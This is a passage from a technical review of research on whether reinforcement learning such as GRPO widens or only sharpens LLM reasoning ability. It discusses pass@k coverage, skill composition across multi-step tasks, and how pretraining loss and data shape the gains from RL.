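Like many GRPO recipes, this one penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, which at first was the starting model. As the trained model moved away, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward and progress slowed. When test scores fell or stopped rising, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. In the first of their eight successive runs, continuing without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on programming-contest problems.

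Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't test whether training widened the range of problems the model can solve. Some of the puzzle gain comes from formatting, a complication Wu and colleagues also met with ProRL. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They suggest that more fine-tuning data might help the model get started on these puzzles.

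The large-k evidence for long training therefore comes from ProRL itself, which kept its lead on only three kinds of puzzle when Wu and colleagues retested it.

Both projects began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to imitate long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A rare strategy that reinforcement learning made common could therefore have come from DeepSeek-R1. These experiments show what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, but they provide little evidence of how much it could improve the same small model straight from pretraining.

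### The same training can widen and narrow

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO. A second version of the Qwen model also trained on 5,000 coding problems. They drew 1,024 responses to every question in six benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@1024.

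| Benchmark | Qwen: base | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: mathematics and code | Gemma: base | Gemma: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 | 81.3 / 94.8 | 82.7 / 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 | 24.4 / 80.0 | 27.8 / 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 | 18.1 / 66.7 | 20.5 / 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 | 23.3 / 55.7 | 21.2 / 54.9 |
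| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 36.7 / 100 | 46.0 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 98.5 | 39.0 / 97.0 | 38.6 / 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 | 9.1 / 16.0 | 7.3 / 30.0 |

Coverage fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons and rose in 7. BoxNet, where a model plans how to move colored boxes to their targets, was the only benchmark on which coverage rose for all three trained models. The base models also solved the fewest problems on BoxNet, and none of the training problems were BoxNet puzzles.

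The AIME changes are small. After mathematics training, the Qwen model no longer solved two AIME 2024 questions. The base model had answered one of them correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The trained model also solved two AIME 2025 questions that the base model had not, one with 24 correct responses and the other with one. The three changes that depend on three or fewer correct responses could easily reverse with a new set of samples.

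Some changes on other benchmarks are far too large for that. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma went from 0 correct plans in 1,024 attempts to 749. On a CodeContests problem that requires summing all pairwise differences in a long list, the Qwen base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The version trained on mathematics and code never succeeded because every program it wrote was too slow.

Gemma's BoxNet results show how coverage can rise while pass@1 falls. Gemma solved 14 new puzzles and lost none, but it gave 2,819 fewer correct responses on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and only 1,011 more on the new ones. The puzzle above accounts for 749 of those 1,011, so Gemma is still very unreliable on most of the new puzzles.

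### Fewer strategies, some of them unseen

To find out what had changed in the solutions, Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions from six benchmarks and 16 responses per question from the Qwen base model and its mathematics-trained version. One language model described the strategy in each response, meaning its main idea regardless of notation or arithmetic mistakes, and grouped responses that used the same strategy. Another model checked the result.

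Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, eight of the base model's 16 responses searched a sorted list, six compared all pairs, and two sorted the positions. All 16 of the trained model's responses searched a sorted list.

In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one question, all 16 base model responses compared every pair of matching positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a faster binary search.

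This doesn't show that the strategies were new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 from the base model would also include some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% is only meaningful when compared with that share. Even the binary search could have been fairly common in the base model, since its absence from 16 responses is compatible with a rate of up to 17%.

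### A model of how training chooses strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a language model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the probability of each strategy on other problems, and the change is larger the more similarly the language model represents the two problems internally.

In their formula, a strategy's probability on a new problem is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the factors by which its probability changed on each training problem. Each factor is raised to the power of that training problem's overlap with the new one. If training continues long enough with a very small penalty for drift, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems survive on each new problem, and these keep their original proportions. A strategy's support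 is the number of training problems it can solve, weighted by their overlap with the new problem.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's success rate on a new problem by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. Suppose the base model uses strategy A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and training favors B and C equally over A until A disappears, leaving B at 83% and C at 17%. If only C solves the problem, the success rate rises from 5% to 17%, but if only A does, it falls from 70% to zero.

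Cheng and colleagues then derive one condition under which coverage must rise and one under which it must fall. Both assume that a valid strategy always succeeds. With 1,024 attempts, and a fifth of the benchmark as the share of affected problems, they are as follows:

- Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the base model's success rate is at most 1 in 4,096 on at least 20% of the problems, and if the trained model's success rate is 0.29% or less on no more than 5% of them.
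- Coverage falls by more than 10 points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems, and if the base model's success rate is 0.29% or less on no more than 5% of them.

The second part of each condition requires the better model to have a usable chance of solving nearly all problems. Otherwise, problems that neither model solves could hide the gains or losses.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. BoxNet doesn't appear to meet the first one, because the mathematics-trained Qwen model still fails on 49 of the 100 puzzles after 1,024 attempts. The analysis proves that coverage can rise without any new strategy, but it assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't show whether a real model ever learns a new one.

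### How learning one problem harms another

Nguyen and colleagues studied the same interaction without assuming a list of strategies. When a training step uses one response to one problem, the logarithm of the probability of another response, to another problem, changes by approximately

learning rate × K × A,

where A is the advantage of the response in the training step and K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. A gradient lists how each parameter would have to change to make a response more probable. If K is positive, rewarding the first response also makes the second more probable. If K is negative, the reward makes the second less probable, even if it is a correct solution.

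In Nguyen and colleagues' GRPO runs on about 40,000 mathematics problems, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Meanwhile, updates increasingly affected problems outside their own batch, and the base model's correct solutions to those problems became less and less probable. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of earlier correct solutions went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation is consistent with updates lowering pass@k by making correct solutions to other problems less probable, but it is not proof of the cause.

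The losses fall mainly on hard problems. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% produces almost no updates of its own, but updates from easier problems still change the model's output probabilities on it. The hard problem's own updates are too rare to correct harmful changes. Nguyen and colleagues call the result *winner-take-all*. Their method trains only on problems with low success rates and adds a penalty to preserve the model's earlier behavior. It raised pass@k during training, whereas GRPO lowered it.

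Cheng and colleagues found similar damage outside mathematics. Training a Qwen model on mathematics lowered its score on a test of calling software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%. When a user asked for five facts about axolotls, the base model made one correct call. The trained model made the same call, then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong. But the same training raised the model's score on a reading-comprehension test from 11.8% to 53.6%.

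### A new ability or a rare one made common?

The DELTA and BoxNet results count as widening. It is harder to tell whether the ability was new, because 1,024 failures only show that the base model's success rate was probably below 0.29%. Gemma solved one puzzle 749 times after training, so its success rate probably rose at least 250-fold, but that rate may have started at 0.1% or at one in a billion.

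If the base model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a laboratory could find the first success by sampling more, and ordinary RLVR could then improve the rate. If it succeeds once in a trillion, no practical amount of sampling will help, and training needs another signal. DELTA used 768 responses per training step, so a success rate of 0.023%, the highest consistent with its test results, would have produced about one success every six steps. Yet plain GRPO made no progress, which suggests that the true rate was much lower or that such rare successes were too weak a signal.

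The direct test is to sample more from the base model, but this takes a lot of compute. If the base model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, researchers need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. A test that needs less compute would use the trained model's own solutions. For each correct one, researchers can calculate the probability that the base model would have written exactly that text and divide it by the trained model's probability for the same text. The average of this ratio over all the trained model's responses, with wrong ones counted as zero, equals the base model's success rate. In practice the estimate is noisy, and it tends to be too low if the trained model has dropped some of the base model's correct approaches. But it could distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion, which Yue and colleagues' perplexity test can't do because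 it averages over tokens.

Repeating the estimate at checkpoints during training would also show when the success rate rose. If it rose while the model was succeeding only at other tasks, the model gained the ability by practicing those tasks. Training amplified an ability the model already had if the rate rose only after the first sampled success on this task.

### Where widening has appeared

The clearest gains come from tasks the base model almost always fails, but a low starting point doesn't guarantee improvement. PREPEND, for example, stayed at zero.

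The second requirement is a signal that guides the model towards its first success. In DELTA, this came from the share of tests passed or from practice on puzzles with the same underlying idea. In the curriculum study, it came from a few dozen written solutions per round. The BoxNet gains came from mathematics training, presumably because it strengthened habits that planning also needs, but the same training made the models worse at some questions elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown how to predict from the training data alone which problems a model will become able to solve and which it will stop being able to solve.

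Coverage also depends on how much weight training gives to hard problems. MaxRL and Nguyen and colleagues' method give them more weight, and preserved or raised coverage that GRPO lost. The only evidence that reinforcement learning widens coverage at 32 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons, comes from DAPO-32B on AIME, and it depends on a language model's judgment of which solutions were sound.

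## Can more reliable steps make whole new tasks possible?

Whether a gain is sharpening or widening also depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, errors are independent, and the model can't repair a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^50.

| Success rate of each step | Whole task, one attempt | Within 16 attempts | Within 1,024 attempts |
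|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7.9% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 60.5% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | about 100% | about 100% |

Training that raises a model's success rate on every step of a task from 90% to 99% counts as pure sharpening if researchers test the steps one at a time, because the model could already solve each step within two or three attempts before training. If they test the whole task with 16 attempts, it looks like widening, because coverage rises from 7.9% to nearly 100%. With 1,024 attempts, it looks like sharpening again. But if the success rate on each step starts at 80%, the gain counts as widening even with 1,024 attempts, although the model has learned no new step.

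### Correlated errors, repairs and impossible steps

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose each task has 50 steps, which succeed 90% of the time on average, but 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 81% on the other half. The model then completes 30.3% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 0.5% if every step had an independent 90% chance of success. It completes only about 50% within 16 attempts and 51% within 1,024, because it almost never completes the harder tasks. Assuming independence therefore underestimates success in one attempt here and overestimates success within 1,024.

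Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent catches a failed step with probability c, undoes it and tries again, and never rejects a correct step, the formula for repeated tries within one response applies to each step. For example, catching 80% of errors raises a step's success rate from 90% to 97.8%.

| Share of errors caught | 50 steps at 90% each | 50 steps at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
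| None | 0.5% | 60.5% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 77.7% |
| 80% | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 57.6% | 95.1% |

An agent that catches 90% of its errors and retries those steps cuts its error rate per step about tenfold. Retrying adds little work, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tries and catches 80% of its errors needs only about 54 tries to get through 50 steps.

But a model that rechecks its work can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on *OMEGA*, a collection of generated mathematics problems. On the easiest problems, about 38% of its wrong responses had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In the 50-step example, an agent that caught 80% of its errors would see its success rate fall from 33.3% to 12.1% if it also spoiled 2% of its correct steps.

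Models may also stop carrying out the steps. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, the share of the text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to below 40% on the hardest, and guesses took its place. The calculations that remained were more accurate, so compounding arithmetic errors can't fully explain failure on long problems.

A single step that the model rarely gets right limits its success on the whole task. If 49 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds 1% of the time, the task succeeds 0.95% of the time, and improving the 49 further can't raise that above 1%. Making those steps more reliable still helps the model learn the hard one, because complete successes become more common. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a complete success is 0.09% when the 49 steps each succeed 90% of the time, and 14% when they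 each succeed 99.9% of the time. But if the last step never succeeds, no group will contain a complete success.

### Teaching a model to chain functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Like the puzzles in DELTA, these tasks could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

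In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted the output of one function at a time from its code. Yuan and colleagues then trained the model on its own correct answers with the code removed, so it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the prompts contained only function names, often nested, as in func_2(func_16(x)). They trained the model on some of the functions in this stage and tested it on the rest.

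| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | about 0 |
| Supervised training on two nested functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two nested functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions also raised accuracy on problems with four, from 1% to about 15%. The supervised method trained the model over several rounds on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems.

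The first row of the table doesn't fit the simple multiplication argument. That model was right about 90% of the time on single functions, so if its errors were independent, it would be right 81% of the time on two functions and 73% on three. It scored far lower because it didn't know how to chain functions. In more than half of its answers to three-function problems, it ignored the nesting. Training on two-function problems eliminated this mistake. The reliability of individual steps then became the main limit, since the most common remaining error was a wrong output from an individual function.

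The lead over the starting model also grew with the number of attempts. On five nested functions, a model trained on both single and paired functions led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with about a thousand. In mathematics, the lead usually shrinks with more attempts. The result on nested functions counts as widening at about a thousand attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They first used supervised training to teach a model the basics of both tasks. Reinforcement learning on the string functions alone then raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from 17% to 35%. Without the supervised Countdown training, the model failed completely.

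One weakness is that the roughly 116,000 single-function examples in the first stage may have taught the model to expect only one function, so some of the gain could come from unlearning that habit. The tasks are also artificial, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and real work seldom divides into such clean steps.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on sets of 1,000 problems and tested how far the gains extended.

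- **Harder versions of the same problem.** After training on the two easiest levels, the model usually improved on the next level too. On a family of logic puzzles, where it started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points.
- **Combinations of two skills.** The model practised two skills separately and then faced problems that needed both. Accuracy on one skill, problems about rotated polygons, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on combined problems mostly rose by about 6 points or less.
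- **New strategies.** When the test problems looked familiar but needed a different method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On matrix rank, where the untrained model had solved 70% of such problems, training lowered the score by 30 points.

Training on harder problems didn't always help either. When the model trained on four levels of problems about greatest common divisors, its accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3%.

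The weak results on combined skills don't refute the 50-step argument, because those problems require more than doing familiar steps in sequence. For example, after practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Another possible explanation, from Yuan and colleagues, is that training on separate skills gives a model no incentive to combine them. Their own model that practised only single functions failed in the same way.

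### Rewarding the parts or the whole

A developer training an agent for long tasks can reward each step separately or only the finished result. Rewarding each step gives GRPO more to learn from at first, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. When each of 50 steps succeeds 90% of the time, 92% of groups of 16 whole-task attempts contain no success. In groups of 16 attempts at a single step, all the attempts have the same outcome only 18.5% of the time.

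At 99% per step the comparison reverses, because 85% of single-step groups are all correct, while hardly any whole-task groups are all correct or all wrong. Long tasks could therefore keep providing a training signal after their individual steps have become too easy to provide one. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a whole-task attempt is 50 times as long and the checker doesn't identify which step went wrong.

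He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two approaches directly, using operations on data structures (ways of organising data in a program, such as lists and search trees). They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations, rewarded only if the final state was right. Both versions got the same number of GRPO steps on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems up to length 30.

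Training on single operations made models better at those but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training grew when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and it was widest on segment trees, where a model must work out several branches and then merge them. On segment trees, every version was nearly perfect on single operations, but the accuracy of the version trained only on those fell to almost zero on longer problems. The version trained on whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

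The model that practised sequences performed more operations in the same number of training steps, so some of its lead may come from extra practice. Extra practice wouldn't explain the segment-tree result, though, because accuracy on single operations was already nearly perfect.

He and colleagues also proved that the whole task's failure rate is at most C times the error rate in single-step practice, where C is at least the number of steps. If the practice matches the situations that arise in the whole task, C equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate over 50 steps allows a failure rate of up to 50%. If errors were independent, the failure rate would be 39.5%. C grows when whole tasks lead to situations that are rare in practice, such as a deletion straight after an insertion. If practice never covers a situation that arises in the whole task, such as having several branches open at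 once, the bound gives no guarantee, even if the model makes no errors in practice.

Transfer from whole tasks to their steps is easier to explain. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the task, a model that rarely fails the task must rarely fail its first step. This argument is weaker when the model can correct its mistakes.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test of tool use. Training on requests that need one function call didn't transfer well to requests that need several, while training on several calls worked for both. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and a task with a handful of calls is much shorter than an agent task that takes hours.

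*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. It joins two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models of four sizes were trained on such pairs and then tested on chains of three problems. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, solved 69.4% of the chains, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems alone. If errors were independent, its accuracy on each problem would be 89% rather than 74%. A model with 14 billion parameters gained less, scoring 80.4% compared with 70.1%.

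Training on long tasks can't supply a method the model lacks. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve chains of 2 to 5 arithmetic operations in an invented notation, then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of 6 to 9. Some problems asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Models that had learned both forward and backward reasoning reached at least 95% on both kinds, while models that had learned only one made essentially no progress on the problems suited to the other method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge during reinforcement learning.

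Rewarding a model only for completing the whole task doesn't guarantee that it will solve a wider range of tasks, either. Shen and colleagues rewarded their larger chess models only when every move in a puzzle's solution was right, and the models' pass@16 barely changed.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a problem's structure matters as well as its length. In Countdown, reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with new arrangements of sub-calculations. The models mastered calculations that split into balanced halves before long lopsided ones, some of which remained unreliable. So the number of steps alone can't predict which long tasks will become possible.

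### What single-answer mathematics can miss

Extra attempts make up for unreliable steps only up to a certain task length. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 66-step task succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Four times as many attempts would allow only about 13 more steps, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length. Raising each step's success rate to 99% would allow about 690 steps with the original 1,024 attempts.

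A mathematics solution is also a chain of steps, but most benchmark problems are short enough for a base model to solve within a few hundred attempts. On these problems, pass@k barely rises when each step becomes more reliable. On a task ten times as long, the same improvement could let a model sometimes finish when it otherwise never would. The results on single-answer mathematics may therefore understate how much sharpening helps on long tasks.

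The results on the BoxNet planning puzzles fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised coverage on these puzzles for both Qwen and Gemma, although they didn't measure the reliability of individual steps. The string-function and data-structure experiments suggest that the benefit depends on training that includes chains of steps. A model trained only on short problems might become more reliable at every part of a long task but still be unable to combine the parts.

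## How far does pretraining set the limit?

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models that lacked a method before reinforcement learning did not develop one during it. Many researchers suspect this holds in general and that later training can only amplify what pretraining has put within reach. "Within reach" can mean two different things.

In the strict sense, a response is within a model's reach if the model gives it any probability above zero. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in this sense the claim that pretraining sets the limit rules out nothing, not even proofs that no mathematician has found.

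In the practical sense, a response is within reach if a training run is likely to sample it, and that depends on the size of the run. When Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess puzzles, 2,000 steps gave each model about 66 attempts at each training puzzle. A puzzle that a model solves 1% of the time has about an even chance of going unsolved in 66 attempts. Practice on other puzzles may raise that rate, so pretraining decides only where the limit starts. The question is how much of the final result depends on that starting point.

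### What pretraining has to get right

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the practical claim a mathematical form. They draw a response y to a prompt x from the training data, then divide the probability of that response in the data, π_D, by its probability under the model, π̂. Their *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

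It counts what the model misses, so lower is better, unlike with pass@k. Suppose a certain proof makes up 10% of the responses to a prompt in the data, and the model writes it 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 1,000, so the proof counts as missed at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-n with about N samples falls short of a target policy's success rate by roughly Cov_N, measured against that policy. Covering the training data well therefore helps with a task only if the data contain correct responses to it reasonably often.

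Developers usually judge pretraining by its loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token. Summing this loss over whole responses and subtracting the entropy of the data gives a KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio above. The loss therefore depends on the average log ratio, while best-of-n depends on how many responses have a very large ratio. The table compares two hypothetical models on prompts that each have one right response, the only one that appears in the data.

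| Probability of the right response | KL divergence | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 5% on every prompt | 3.0 nats | 5% | 99.4% |
| Model B: 100% on four-fifths of prompts, one in a million on the rest | 2.8 nats | 80% | 80.0% |

Model B has the lower loss. It does much better with one attempt but worse with a hundred. Reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to learn from on a fifth of its prompts.

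Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained transformers to find paths through graphs. KL divergence kept falling during training, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile was the better predictor for large N.

Developers can't compute the coverage profile directly because nobody knows the true probability of a response in ordinary text. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. Each version is compared with every other version by counting the held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A version's score is its highest count in any comparison, and the lowest score wins. In the graph task, the tournament picked better models for best-of-n than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

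Next-token training still tends to improve coverage, because severe misses raise the loss. If a model gives a training response 1/N of the probability it should, its total loss on that response is log N higher than that of a model that matches the data. A model with many such misses can't have the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on the share of misses, and the bound shrinks as the training set grows.

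A model can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is very high. Suppose a response occurs once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, a model that fits the examples exactly gives it zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of cases. In the graph task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while the coverage profile at the end of training did not.

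The theory assumes that the model can represent the data exactly and that pretraining prompts resemble later ones. It proves more about best-of-n than about reinforcement learning, whose minimum requirements Chen and colleagues describe as unclear. Because the measure applies to whole responses, it can exaggerate the problem when many different texts lead to the right answer.

### Pretraining loss and success after reinforcement learning

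The average loss was a very good predictor in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. They then fine-tuned models on 33,000 puzzles with written-out search and applied GRPO on 62,300 puzzles. Because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, their main analysis covers only 36 combinations of size and pretraining data, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

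They fitted the results on puzzles of intermediate difficulty with the formula

pass@1 = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref),

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the success rate at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher success rate after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and success rate had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 means that ranking the models by loss gives exactly the same order as ranking them by success rate. More reinforcement learning therefore made the results depend more closely on pretraining. In the fitted curve for 10²⁰ operations, each drop of about 0.05 in the loss roughly doubles pass@1.

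Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute (correlation 0.84). Ten times as much pretraining data added about 1.7 points to that gain, and model size mattered less. This relationship did not hold on easy puzzles because the stronger models were close to the maximum score.

When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 points. The error rose to 4.8 points when they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, which is a reason to be careful about applying the formula to much larger models.

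The most direct evidence of a limit comes from the 20-million-parameter models, the only ones that trained long enough to approach a plateau. Shen and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each of ten runs to estimate the success rate that unlimited reinforcement learning would reach. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, although the models differed only in how much pretraining they had. Pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation in these estimates. The estimates are extrapolations, but a fourfold difference is hard to attribute to curve fitting alone.

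Pretraining mattered even more for success over many attempts. In the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, while using the same compute for more pretraining often raised it. For pass@1, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the compute budget. In the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. The exact split matters little, because a wide range of splits comes within half a point of the best result.

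These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that average loss is a poor guide to best-of-n. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues' models differed enormously in size and training data, so their losses also differed widely. Chen and colleagues' examples include versions of a model whose loss was still improving while its coverage got worse. The chess loss was also measured on chess games, the same subject as the puzzles. A loss averaged over general web text would probably be a weaker guide to chess.

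Shen and colleagues repeated the test in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. They saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each on written solutions, and applied GRPO on about 25,000 problems. Models with lower pretraining loss again had higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. About 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, so the loss was again computed mostly on text about the tested subject. They tested only one model size and measured only pass@1.

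### Right and wrong moves

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so researchers can calculate how training changes the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model on test puzzles, averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning per position.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred and left the correct move outside the top three.

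One hard puzzle showed both effects. The pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most probable, though a competing wrong move kept a large share.

A model can still find a move that has a probability below 5%. At 4%, the move has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. But if a solution needs three such moves and their chances are independent, the model finds it only about once in 16,000 attempts.

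A faulty checker can't explain why wrong moves became more likely, because each puzzle has a unique solution and the model earned a reward only if it found every move. The model never trained on the test puzzles, so the wrong moves must have become more likely because of what it learned from other puzzles. For example, it may have learned that a certain kind of attack usually works and then tried it where it doesn't.

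This lowers pass@k. Suppose the probability of a wrong move rises from 60% to 90% while that of the right move falls from 4% to 1%. The chance of finding the right move within 16 attempts drops from 48% to 15%. Shen and colleagues think pass@16 hardly changed overall because such losses offset the gains from recovered moves.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning had raised all the fine-tuned model's move probabilities to the same power, as power sampling does with whole responses. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, but it accounted for only 17% of the change. The best exponent for each position ranged from 1.14 to 2.81 across the middle half of positions. So the model became sharper on average, but by very different amounts in different positions.

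### How much exposure is enough?

More pretraining helps, but a model may need surprisingly little exposure to a subject before reinforcement learning can build on it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used 100-million-parameter models and computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out credit for lucky guesses.

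In one experiment, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems in this range but not pass@128. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 improved consistently when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could still sometimes solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems was less effective.

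In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but only on two-operation problems set in a second kind. They varied how much of the pretraining data came from the second kind. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skills to the second kind of story, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

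This suggests that pretraining has to supply the basic pieces but not solutions to the hard problems. However, the tasks were artificial. Half of the reinforcement learning problems, including long ones, also used the second story, so the models got plenty of practice with it later.

### More pretraining, and better data

Developers can raise the limit before reinforcement learning by pretraining for longer. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on early versions failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. Versions with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k after it, so developers can predict with little compute whether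 reinforcement learning will work by sampling from the base model.

Bansal and colleagues also found that GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a pretrained model. When they fine-tuned the model on written solutions before applying GRPO, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during GRPO. They conclude that the sharpening reported in earlier work comes from the fine-tuning stage.

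That conclusion is too strong, because a test with 32 attempts can't show whether the pretrained model would have solved the same problems with more. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but they solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts at each problem.

Pretraining data can affect the gain from reinforcement learning more than model size does. Bansal and colleagues found that GRPO helped a 1-billion-parameter model less on the harder MATH problems, so they tried two changes. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data scored higher both before and after GRPO, but its gain from GRPO was no bigger. Keeping the smaller model and mixing 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning throughout its pretraining made the gain much larger. The added text increased pretraining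 compute by about a fifth, while the larger model needed about four times the original amount.

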